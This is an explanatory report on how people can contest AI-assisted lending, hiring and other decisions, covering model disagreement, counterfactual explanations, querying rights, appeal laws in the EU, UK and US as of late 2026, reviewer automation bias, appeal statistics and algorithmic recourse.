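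The theorem assumes that the operator's model is a random draw from this process, so it does not apply if the operator has good reason to think its model is better than the alternatives. It also assumes that the applicant's recorded features contain no errors. Estimating the bound requires drawing the comparison models independently from the same process, because an operator that trained 100 near-copies of its own model would find very little disagreement.

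With a limited number of models, the estimate is too low on average. If the process produced approvals and refusals equally often, the true bound would be 0.5, but samples of 100 models would give an average of about 0.46. A bound of zero does not rule out error, because 100 models trained on the same misleading data could all be wrong.

A bound of 0.38 doesn't show the direction of the error. It would be the same if 62 models had approved the applicant and only 38 had refused her, although her case would then be much stronger. When most of the models agree with the lender, the lender can fairly reply that refusal is still the better-supported decision. Disagreement on that scale seems a better reason to review the case and collect more evidence than to reverse the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend that operators tell people about the disagreement in their case, and the actual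 split would be more informative than the bound. Finding the split would be expensive, because the operator would have to train many models that all met its standards for accuracy and fairness.

### Discrimination and the Kyle Behm case

Somebody who complains of discrimination can argue that the operator should not have considered a feature, whether or not it predicts anything. She need not claim that the model misjudged her. A counterfactual is much stronger evidence for this kind of complaint, because the complaint is about how the decision depended on that feature. Huang and Grote think a statement such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" might be enough on its own.

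An operator is unlikely to volunteer that statement, and many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision. Huang and Grote's example is Kenji, who would have got a job with one more year of experience, but would also have got it if he had been white. A program that looks for the smallest change that would reverse the decision might report only the year of experience. Worse, an employer could choose whichever explanation suited it, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh call "explanation hacking". Huang and Grote argue that Kenji should be free to rely on any counterfactual that involves an inadmissible feature, as long as the effect is robust enough to justify a review.

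Kyle Behm's case shows how much else a person may need to challenge a decision. Bloomberg View's *Personality Tests Are Failing American Workers* (2018) reports that Behm, a college student with bipolar disorder, applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket in 2012 and failed its personality test. He learned this from a friend who worked there, but most applicants never hear back. He also recognised some of the questions from a mental health assessment. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* lists statements that such tests ask people to agree or disagree with, including "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood changes."

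His father, a lawyer, got him to apply to six more companies that used the same test. He failed each time, and his father filed complaints against all seven. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the US agency that enforces the law against workplace discrimination, added the complaints against Kroger and PetSmart to an investigation it had already begun. One of the seven, Lowe's, later said it had changed its application process so that it could more readily consider people with mental health disabilities. That change was for future applicants, and neither report mentions a company reversing its decision about Behm.

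A counterfactual could have established that Behm would have got an interview with a better score. He would still have had to show that his illness lowered the score and that it was irrelevant to the job. Huang and Grote note that he had reports from earlier jobs indicating that the illness hadn't affected his work. Another applicant with the same illness and the same counterfactual might have no such reports. Behm managed without a counterfactual, but he had a friend at the company, remembered the questions and had a lawyer in the family.

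Checking for discrimination also quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Suppose a hiring model gives three points for being white and three for being a man, and an applicant who is neither needs five more points to get an interview. Changing only her race or only her sex would not get her an interview, but changing both would. Ruling out discrimination therefore requires testing every combination of changes. If each feature has just one alternative value, n features give 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, which is 31 for five features and 1,023 for ten.

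Even a complete set of these tests could miss discrimination that works through other information. The first version of Smart Check was biased against applicants with a non-Western nationality, but a counterfactual that changed only an applicant's nationality would not have changed the score, because nationality was not one of the model's inputs.

### Letting people query the model

If operators can't be trusted to choose the right counterfactuals, decision subjects could choose their own. Huang and Grote propose letting people put a limited number of questions to the model, which would have let Behm test his suspicion about the personality test directly. Freiesleben and colleagues also recommend such limited access, mainly so that people can find out whether correcting a record would change the result.

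Under the proposal in *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026), a person could ask within 30 days of an adverse decision for access to a test version of the model that made it. She could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application and see the resulting scores, but not how the model works. A standard set of 10 to 15 tests would cover the usual protected characteristics, and she could use the remaining queries to test her own suspicions.

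Under Stewart's proposal, an applicant would have grounds to appeal if a supposedly irrelevant change to her application turned a refusal into an approval, or moved her by more than 15 percentile points in the ranking. The operator would then have to justify the difference, but not necessarily reverse its decision. In Stewart's invented example, Maria, who is 58, scores 0.42, too low for an interview. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71, above the threshold of 0.60. That looks like age discrimination, though the employer might answer that the later date also implies less experience, which was relevant to the job. Stewart leaves such disputes to whoever hears the appeal, so it makes sense for the standard to trigger a review without deciding its outcome.

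Fifty queries are enough to test every combination of five features with two values each, but six features would take 63. The standard tests would easily find Kenji's case. If they changed one characteristic at a time, they would miss an applicant who was refused for being neither white nor a man. More queries would help, but they would also make it easier to reconstruct the model or infer private information from its answers, which is why Huang and Grote accept a limit.

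A decision subject also has to know what to ask. Huang and Grote suggest that case workers could help, as they do in social work, but acknowledge that this would make contestability considerably more expensive. Stewart proposes running the standard tests automatically and providing publicly funded help with harder cases. Operators might also cheat by having a system detect the usual test queries and answer them more fairly than it treats real applicants. Stewart compares this to emissions fraud and proposes unannounced audits with unusual queries.

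In Stewart's review of 168 legal cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, claimants who had at least partial access to evidence succeeded in 101 of the 109 cases that had ended, compared with one of 11 for those who had none. Four claimants received detailed explanations but no access to evidence, and all four lost. Stewart warns that most of the gap probably reflects which cases reach court, since lawyers turn down claims that they can't prove. The review's methods weaken the comparison further. It includes regulators' cases that qualified because they had produced a settlement or a formal finding, and it counts claimants as having partial access if they could make a specific, testable allegation. Strong cases would therefore tend to appear in the group with access, regardless of how much the access helped.

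Neither Stewart nor Huang and Grote report a trial of querying with real applicants. Querying seems most promising for challenges based on wrong data or direct discrimination, where one well-chosen question can settle how the model behaves. It can't reveal that equally good models would give different results, because the person queries only one of them, and it can't assess an overlooked fact if the model has no input for it.

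### Grounds that the former carers lack

The 400 former carers could use their queries to prove that the lender would have approved them without the gap in their employment, but the lender would agree, since that is its policy. Their records are accurate, so they have no errors to challenge. Pointing to equally good models would not help either if the lender applied the same policy to every model. They also could not argue that the lender overlooked their years of care, because it deliberately chose to count the gap against them.

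Freiesleben and colleagues accept this limit. They call a decision "normatively correct" if it follows the principle the operator is committed to, whether or not that principle is morally justified. They recognise that people may have ethical objections to the principle or the threshold, but leave these aside to concentrate on errors. This approach has a practical advantage because most disputes never reach a court, and an operator is more likely to give way to an argument from principles it already holds.

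Behm was in a better position than the carers. Even if the personality test worked exactly as the employers wanted, he could challenge it under disability law, a standard they had not chosen. The carers would need a comparable standard or a way to influence the lender's policy. *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) similarly distinguishes holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness under existing rules from having a say in what the rules are.

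## Appeal and human review in law and in practice

Good grounds are of little use unless there is a procedure for putting them to somebody who can change the decision. Take an applicant whom the lender refused because her credit file lists another person's debt. A complete appeal has eight steps:

1. The lender notifies her that it has refused her, that a model made or influenced the decision, and that she can appeal.
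2. It gives reasons that are specific enough to point her to the debt.
3. It lets her see the record it used.
4. She submits her objection and her evidence, at little or no cost.
5. A reviewer with the authority to change the decision considers the case again.
6. The reviewer replies by a deadline.
7. If she is right, the lender approves the loan and corrects the record, so that the same debt doesn't count against her next time.
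8. If the reviewer turns her down, she can go to a regulator, a court or some other outside body.

A failure at an early step usually makes the later ones useless. Kyle Behm would have failed at the first step if a friend hadn't told him about his personality test. The Houston teachers knew their scores but could not check how the algorithm had produced them, so they had little to submit.

Who reviews the decision also matters. According to Lyons, Miller and Velloso in *Fair and Responsible AI* (2021), research on procedural justice indicates that people find an appeal less fair when the original decision-maker hears it. They also cite a study of social media users who complained of unclear instructions, unanswered appeals and no way to reach a human. An independent court would avoid having the original decision-maker hear the appeal, but courts could not handle every dispute about decisions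 made on this scale, so most appeals have to start with the operator.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, found that people want to involve others in an appeal, which the eight steps present as a private exchange between one person and one organisation. They interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes, and asked each to imagine that an Amsterdam algorithm had flagged them for illegal holiday letting. The participants wanted to talk the decision through with officials, get help from outsiders such as legal advisers, hear from others in the same position, and know who was responsible for what. The city had never deployed the system, so no participant had a real case, but their wish for help even in a hypothetical dispute suggests that people are unlikely to manage a real appeal well alone.

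Even a faultless appeal would leave the 400 former carers without a loan. What they can demand beyond that depends on the law.

### Legal rights in December 2026

Neither the EU, the UK nor the US has a general right of appeal against decisions made with AI. People have to rely on several narrower laws:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Decisions covered | What a person can demand |
|---|---|---|---|
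| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22, EU | In force, with amendments under negotiation | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Human intervention, a chance to give her view, and a way to contest the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86, EU | Start date open to argument | Significant decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, even if a person made them | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
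| Digital Services Act, Articles 20 and 21, EU | In force | An online platform's decision to restrict content or an account, or not to act on a report | A free internal complaint, then a non-binding ruling from an outside body |
| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, UK | Relevant part in force since February 2026 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision |
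| SB 26-189, Colorado | Due to start on 1 January 2027 | Consequential decisions that automated technology materially influences | Meaningful human review of an adverse outcome |
| Consumer privacy regulations, California | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 | Significant decisions in which technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement | An opt-out, unless the business offers a human appeal |

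Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions of this kind, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or EU or national law authorises it. The rights in the table apply under the first two exceptions. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must provide its own suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" leaves a gap, since an operator could have an employee approve whatever a model recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case where a bank refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated the applicant's score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the agency could have denied making any decision, and the bank might not have known how the agency had reached the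 score. However, an applicant who successfully challenges the agency only gets a new score, and she still has to persuade the bank to reconsider her application.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can find out about such a decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that a complex formula was not enough. It might be enough to explain how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If a company objects that this would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the competing interests, a procedure that could have helped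 the Houston teachers.

Article 22 may soon change. The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, has been more cautious, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed its apparent decision to leave the article's structure alone. A later negotiating text, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), still refers to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, but its preamble says an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it. That would make it easier for the lender to justify involving no human at the start.

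EU governments agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Until the two agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

The AI Act's right to an explanation is broader in one respect, because it covers decisions that a person made with a system's help, but it does not include a right to have the decision reconsidered. The right's start date is unclear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but that summer the Council of the EU (2026) adopted an amending law to simplify the Act. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise text postponed certain obligations for the high-risk systems listed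 in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not in the chapter with those obligations, so a rejected loan applicant could argue that it already applies. The lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

The UK has relaxed its own version of Article 22. An operator there no longer needs one of three exceptions to make a significant decision by machine, unless the decision relies on especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, but it must provide the safeguards in the table. This may make little practical difference to the applicant with the wrong debt on her file, who can ask for a human to reconsider in both the EU and the UK, but someone who objects to automation itself has lost more.

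The Digital Services Act sets out the fullest procedure, though it exempts small platforms. A platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after its decision. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, which cannot be fully automated. A user who is still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute settlement body. The body normally has 90 days to decide and charges the user little or nothing, but it cannot force the platform to comply.

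In the United States, Colorado's governor signed SB 26-189 on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's broader AI Act of 2024. The new law is due to take effect in January, but only if the attorney general has finished the necessary rules (Skadden, *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). Colorado gives people a right to human review but no right to opt out, whereas California gives them a right to opt out that a business can avoid by offering an appeal to a human reviewer (DLA Piper, 2026).

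None of these laws entitles the carers to a different lending standard. A reviewer who reconsiders a carer's application under the GDPR, the UK Act or the Colorado law can apply the lender's policy again. Some provisions come closer to addressing complaints about values. Article 22 and the Californian opt-out recognise an objection to automation itself, which resembles the Participation Council's objection to Smart Check. But California lets a business replace the opt-out with an appeal, so someone who objected to the method may get only a second decision about the result. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to respect fundamental rights when they apply their terms, which gives users a standard that the platform did not write. Colorado's definition of an adverse outcome, as Skadden describes it, includes a materially worse price and doesn't require a mistake. A carer charged more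 because of her employment gap could therefore have her case reviewed, though the reviewer might still agree with the lender.

A right to an explanation may be more useful to a carer who is refused a loan than a right to a review. If the lender has to disclose that it counts gaps in employment against applicants, carers can find out that they share a complaint and take it to someone who can change the policy.

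### Whether reviewers find the errors

Most of these laws assume that a human reviewer will notice what the model got wrong. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people are generally unable to do what the policies expect of them. He thinks such policies can also do harm, because they make a faulty algorithm look safe enough to use and let agencies and vendors shift blame for its mistakes to front-line staff. Under his alternative, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its form of oversight works. The public could then review the proposal and reject it.

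Later experiments mostly support his doubts. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one programmed to be fair. Their oversight did not prevent the discrimination, and their own biases affected the results even with the fair system.

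Expertise makes human reviewers less likely to follow an AI system's mistakes, but not enough to make them reliable. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to about 46%, even though they could see the same images as the supposed AI.

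One important piece of evidence on the other side comes from real decisions. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania where a technical fault had made a risk-scoring tool display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They didn't know about the fault, but they had listened to the caller and could look up the family's history, so they could check the score against other information.

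None of these studies tested appeals. Participants made first decisions, usually without any sign that a case was disputed. An appeal reviewer knows that somebody thinks the decision is wrong, and may have a letter explaining why. This puts the reviewer in a position more like that of the hotline staff, which is a reason to expect better results, at least if the applicant has submitted something new. A reviewer who sees only the model's score and the record that produced it doesn't have this advantage.

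It may also matter when reviewers see the model's decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that made people think before relying on an AI system's advice, for example by having them decide before they saw its suggestion. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with adding an explanation, but people tended to dislike the ones that worked best. The lender could similarly hide the model's decision until the reviewer had written down a judgement, though each case would take longer.

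People want human review regardless of how many errors it catches. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) reports a conjoint study, which estimates how much each feature matters by having participants repeatedly choose between options that differ in several features at once. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part in the review and a quick answer. They rated human review with participation as the fairest kind, partly because they thought it most likely to get them a favourable result.

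The evidence on perceived fairness is less consistent when researchers separate the parts of the procedure. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, reports that explanations and appeals made people see a decision process as fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. A second set of studies did find a benefit from human intervention, and found that people also cared about who the decision-makers were, what kind of model they used and where the data came from. She recommends treating human intervention as more than a person making the final decision. These results concern acceptance, and do not establish that reviewers whom people consider fair are good at finding mistakes.

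### How many people appeal, and how many win

The best figures on appeals come from health insurance. Most older Americans have public insurance through Medicare, and many choose a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private company runs. These companies require prior authorisation for expensive treatment, meaning they must approve it first. Insurers increasingly use AI in this process, but the published figures combine decisions made with and without it, so they are evidence about appeals in general.

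*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those they reconsidered, so appeals changed about 9% of all denials. Patients have to wait even when a denial is reversed. KFF points out that a reversal does not prove that the insurer made a mistake, since the doctor may have left out a necessary document the first time.

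Reversal rates are lower in newer figures and in other programmes. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers reversed 67% of appealed standard denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in privately managed Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. The 67% is not directly comparable with the 80.7%, because it leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and KFF weighted it by enrolment.

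The difference between programmes may be related to the last step of an appeal. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no automatic outside medical review. According to KFF, the inspector general of the US health department has suggested that insurers may reconsider more carefully when they know somebody else will check. This is plausible, although the programmes also differ in their patients, treatments and rules. If so, outside escalation at the lender could help even applicants who never use it, by changing how the internal reviewers behave.

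Online platforms handle far more disputes. According to European Commission figures, people in the EU challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' internal complaint systems in roughly the first two years of the Digital Services Act, and the platforms reversed about 30% of them. Very few cases went on to outside dispute-settlement bodies, which reviewed a little over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. The large platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so people challenged only a small fraction of them.

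### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

People who appeal are probably not typical of everyone the insurers denied, so the Medicare figures don't show that insurers get four out of five denials wrong. A doctor is more likely to appeal if the case is strong, the treatment is valuable and the paperwork is manageable. Patients who are very ill, or who don't understand the letter, may not appeal even if their case is strong.

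The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) avoided this problem by choosing denials at random. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* examined 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every file, and doctors reviewed the medical records in some cases. HHS OIG estimated that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF found that people appealed against 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won more than 80% of those appeals.

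The share of denials that looked wrong was over 80% among appeals and 13% in a random sample. Part of the gap comes from different definitions, because an appeal can succeed on new documents that would not have made the original denial wrong. The sample was also fairly small, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way if treated as a simple random sample. Neither point comes close to explaining the gap, most of which probably comes from who appeals.

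The two sets of figures also roughly indicate how many mistakes appeals corrected. If people appealed against 7.5% of denials and won about 80% of the time, insurers reversed around 6 in every 100 denials. If every reversal corrected one of the 13 mistaken denials in every 100, appeals corrected nearly half of the mistakes. This is an upper limit, and the true share was probably much lower. Advisory Board (2022) reports that insurers reversed only about 3% of the prior authorisation denials in the inspector general's study.

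Without a random sample of decisions, an outsider can learn very little from appeal figures about the decisions that were not appealed. Suppose Medicare Advantage insurers decided every appeal correctly in 2024. They reversed 9% of their denials, so at least that many were wrong. But nobody examined the 88.5% of denials that went unchallenged, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 9%, if all of those were right, to about 98%, if all were wrong.

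The lender's figures are an example of the same problem in a case where the truth is known. It refused 3,000 people and was wrong about 600, an error rate of 20%. Suppose 48 of the 600 appeal and 34 succeed, while any appeals from the 2,400 people it refused correctly fail. The reversal rate then depends on how many of the 2,400 appeal, even though the model and its mistakes stay the same. If none do, the lender reverses about 70% of the decisions it reconsiders. If 24 do, the rate falls to 47%. If they appeal as often as the 600 do, they add 192 appeals, and the rate is 14%.

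Comparing operators by their reversal rates is risky. In 2024, Centene reversed 95.5% of the Medicare Advantage denials that people appealed, and Kaiser reversed 51.0%. Centene may have made more bad denials, asked for more documents, or been more willing to admit mistakes. Success rates are not consistently higher where fewer people appeal, even though those appeals might be expected to be the strongest cases. In KFF's 2022 figures for the traditional public part of Medicare, people challenged 1.5% of denials for medical equipment and won 63.9% of those challenges, and they challenged 19.6% of denials for ambulance transport and won 26.3%. But they challenged only 6.6% of denials for hospital outpatient services and won 22.2%. Kaiser had the lowest appeal rate among the large insurers and also the lowest success rate.

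### Correcting the lender's 600 mistakes

The 34 successful appeals come from three invented rates. Suppose that 80% of the 600 wrongly refused applicants get a notice they can use, 10% of those appeal, and 70% of the appeals succeed:

600 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 33.6

Only about 34 of the 600 people, or 5.6%, get the decision they should have had, even though the lender has a working appeals procedure in which most justified appeals succeed.

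Because the three rates multiply, a 10% relative improvement in any of them helps equally. What differs is how much room each has to improve:

| Change | People put right | Share of the 600 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 5.6% |
| Everyone gets a usable notice | 42 | 7% |
| Every justified appeal succeeds | 48 | 8% |
| Both of these | 60 | 10% |
| Half of those with a usable notice appeal | 168 | 28% |

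Perfect notices and perfect reviewers would together correct the decisions for 60 people. Raising the appeal rate from 10% to 17% would alone correct them for about 57. The appeal rate matters most here because it is the lowest of the three rates. An operator with a high appeal rate and reviewers who rubber-stamp the model's decisions would need to improve its reviews first.

The rates also affect each other. A clearer notice should lead more people to appeal, but the extra appeals may be weaker, and busier reviewers may examine them less carefully. If half of the applicants with a usable notice appealed but the success rate fell to 40%, the lender would correct 96 refusals, still almost three times as many as before. It could reach that number by letting people appeal with a single click, paying for independent advisers, or automatically sending some refusals to a reviewer. In Medicare Advantage,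 doctors already do some of the work of appealing for patients, since they know the rules and have the records, but loan applicants have nobody comparable.

Automatic review of a random sample does not depend on anyone's willingness to appeal. If the lender reviews 300 of its 3,000 refusals, it can expect 60 of them to be mistakes. Reviewers who found 70% of those mistakes would correct 42. Allowing for some overlap, the sample and the appeals would together help about 73 of the 600 people wrongly refused, or 12%.

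Sampling takes about seven reviews for each refusal the lender corrects. Appeals take about two, if the 34 successes come from 72 appeals, because people who were wrongly refused are more likely to appeal. The assumption that reviewers find 70% of the mistakes is also optimistic for a sample, since applicants who don't know that anyone is looking at their cases can't explain what is wrong, as people who appeal do. If reviewers found only 30%, they would correct 18 refusals. The lender should therefore contact the applicants in the sample, show them their records and ask whether anything is missing.

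The sample is more useful for what the lender can learn from it about everyone else. If reviewers reverse 42 of the 300 refusals, or 14%, the lender can estimate that they would reverse between about 10% and 18% of all its refusals. The true error rate is higher, because reviewers miss some mistakes, but this estimate is a much better guide to it than the reversal rate among appeals. The lender may also find that many mistakes share a cause. Suppose that 200 of the 600 mistakes come from one credit agency that keeps listing repaid debts as unpaid. About 20 of them should turn up among the 300, and the lender could then search its files for the other 180 applicants, who would not have to appeal. Reviewing cases near the threshold, or cases on which equally good models disagree, would probably find more mistakes per review, but the lender would have to correct for how it chose those cases before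 applying the result to its other refusals.

Neither route helps the carers directly, and ordinary appeal statistics can make their complaint look baseless. If 40 of them appeal and lose, the lender might take those results as further evidence that the system works. The random sample should also include about 40 carers, and the reviewers would uphold their refusals. But if the lender asks its reviewers to record why they upheld each decision, it will find that around 13% of the sampled refusals were due to a gap in employment that the applicant spent caring for someone. It could then estimate that its policy excludes about 400 people, none of whom would appear in a count of its errors.

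## Algorithmic recourse: advice on what to change

If a lender applied its own standard correctly when it refused an applicant, an appeal will not help her. Algorithmic recourse would tell her what to change before she applies again. Researchers mostly treat finding this advice as an optimisation problem, which makes it easier to see what the advice depends on.

### Finding the cheapest change

Let x stand for an applicant's features, such as her income and savings, and h(x) for the lender's decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. A is the set of actions she could take, and x(a) is what her features would become if she took action a. The recommended action is the one that solves

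minimise cost(a) over all a in A, subject to h(x(a)) = 1.

*A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem roughly as finding the easiest action a rejected applicant can take that would change the decision. Earlier researchers had mostly solved a simpler version. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues proposed looking for the nearest counterfactual, meaning the set of features closest to the applicant's own that would have led to approval. In 2019 Ustun and colleagues defined recourse as a person's ability to get the outcome she wants from a fixed model, and limited the search to changes that people can make, which excludes changes such as lowering one's age.

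Both versions assume that a person can change one feature without affecting the others. Karimi and co-authors dropped that assumption by treating an action as an intervention in a causal model. The model specifies how changing one feature affects the rest, and an action succeeds if the lender would approve the applicant after all of those effects.

Suppose that a lender approves a loan if

0.5 × income + savings ≥ 25,

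with both amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant has an income of 32 and savings of 5, so she scores 21 and needs 4 more points. If she changes only one thing, she has to save another £4,000 or earn another £8,000.

Which of these is "nearer" depends on how the lender measures distance. Saving £4,000 more is the smaller change in pounds. But Wachter and co-authors divided each change by the amount that the feature typically differs from its median. If that amount is £10,000 for income and £2,000 for savings, the change in savings is 4/2 = 2 and the change in income is 8/10 = 0.8, so the lender would advise her to earn £8,000 more. The formula treats a feature as easy to change if people differ widely in it, although wide differences in income may only mean that incomes are unequal.

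Now suppose that each extra 1 of income also adds 0.25 to her savings. Each extra 1 then adds 0.75 to her score, so she needs 4/0.75 = 5.33, or about £5,330 more income. Her income would then be 37.33 and her savings 6.33, for a score of 25. A lender that ignored this link between income and savings would tell her to earn about £2,670 more than she needs to.

Ignoring causes can also make advice too optimistic. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the example of a lender that requires income to exceed spending by 1, and an applicant who falls short by 0.5. A raise of 0.5 would be enough if her spending stayed the same. But if she spends a fraction α of any extra income, she needs a raise of 0.5/(1 − α). If she spends half of the extra income, she needs a raise of 1, and if she spends all of it, no raise is enough.

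The causal version is better in principle but harder to use because, as Karimi and colleagues point out, nobody can work out the causal model from records alone. A lender may see that people with higher incomes have more savings, but this could be because older people tend to have more of both. For this reason, most of the work they surveyed still used nearest counterfactuals.

Even the right causal model can't guarantee the result, because other circumstances change between applications. Plečko and colleagues compare this to a student who fails an exam and is advised to attend office hours before the resit. She may follow the advice but sleep badly the night before. They propose learning from data on the same people before and after they act, which an operator could collect by tracking what happened to the people it advised.

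### People who cannot follow the advice

Some people can't change features that a general list counts as changeable, so advice to change them is useless to those people. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using artificial loan applicants modelled on German credit records. Applicants could in principle change their income, their savings, and the size and length of the loan, but the researchers ruled out some of these changes for each applicant at random. A program given the true causal relationships then searched for advice that would change the decision and leave the applicant with a realistic combination of features, meaning one at least as likely as the original.

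The program found such advice for 96% of applicants when they could change all four features, 80% with three, 54% with two and 22% with one. A faster program that treated realism as a goal instead of a requirement could change the decision for 84% of applicants who had only one changeable feature, but only 26% of applicants would have ended up with a realistic combination of features.

The average effort needed to follow the advice hardly rose as the limits became stricter, but that average covered only valid recommendations. An operator that reported such an average would leave out everyone for whom it had no valid advice.

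Budde and colleagues had no data on real people's limits, and random limits are probably less restrictive than real ones, which can share causes. For example, the same circumstances may prevent a single parent on a low wage from raising either her income or her savings.

Even when people can make a change, it may be far harder for some than for others. Suppose two applicants each need another £4,000 in savings. One can save £500 a month and needs eight months, while the other can save only £50 a month and needs six years and eight months. A cost function based on the size of the change treats them identically. Budde and colleagues suggest asking applicants beforehand which features they can't change and how hard it would be to change the others. This would improve the advice, but it wouldn't make saving any easier for the second applicant. Budde and colleagues also quote Venkatasubramanian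 and Alfano's worry that disadvantaged people may need recourse most often while having the least time, energy and money to act on it.

### Advice that stops working

The applicant also needs the lender to be using the same rule when she reapplies. Advice that asks for the smallest sufficient change is fragile, because it only just gets her to the required score. If she saves exactly £4,000 while the lender raises that score from 25 to 26, it will refuse her again. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which advice failed after ordinary changes in the data, and even after developers retrained a model on the same data.

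The lender could tell her to save £5,000 instead, but she would then have to save 25% more to guard against a change that might never happen. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) describes a program trained to give advice that stays valid for a set period. A lender could also promise to honour its advice for a year. It would then bear the risk of changes to its model, but it might have to lend to some people whom the new model rates as unsafe.

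Advice can also fail because too many people follow it. Suppose the lender has enough money for 7,000 loans, and 1,000 of the 3,000 people it refused do exactly what it advised. If everyone applies again, 8,000 people will meet the old threshold. The lender will have to raise it, and all 1,000 who followed the advice could be refused again because they only just reached the old one.

Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this problem with four real datasets and two artificial populations, usually with places for 40% of applicants. People advised to reach the original threshold put in effort, but their overall chance of acceptance barely rose. Higher targets worked better. In one test on Californian income data, letting each person change six times as much raised acceptance among those initially refused from about 10% to 51%, but the average effort rose about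 twentyfold.

Jabbari measured these gains only among people who had initially been unsuccessful. The number of places was fixed, so each of them who got a place displaced somebody else. If the changes make people better borrowers, the lender benefits and the borrowers may too. Otherwise, they are competing harder for the same number of loans.

Jabbari's method can reduce wasted effort by advising only some of the people who could reach the old threshold, but somebody has to decide who gets no advice. In one test on a standard income dataset, the method advised 84% of eligible men and 67% of eligible women. Acceptance rose by about 23 percentage points among the men initially refused and 11 among the women. The method balanced total effort against total acceptances and did not factor in equal treatment of men and women.

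### Raising the score without changing the outcome

The loan applicant could reach the threshold by borrowing £4,000 from her sister a week before she applies, but this would not make her more likely to repay. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, give the example of opening dummy credit card accounts to improve a credit score. If many people do this, the accounts stop predicting repayment, the lender retrains its model, and the next person who follows the same advice doesn't benefit. They prove that under certain assumptions repeated retraining settles on a stable model, which would make its advice dependable, but only if people don't respond too strongly to the advice.

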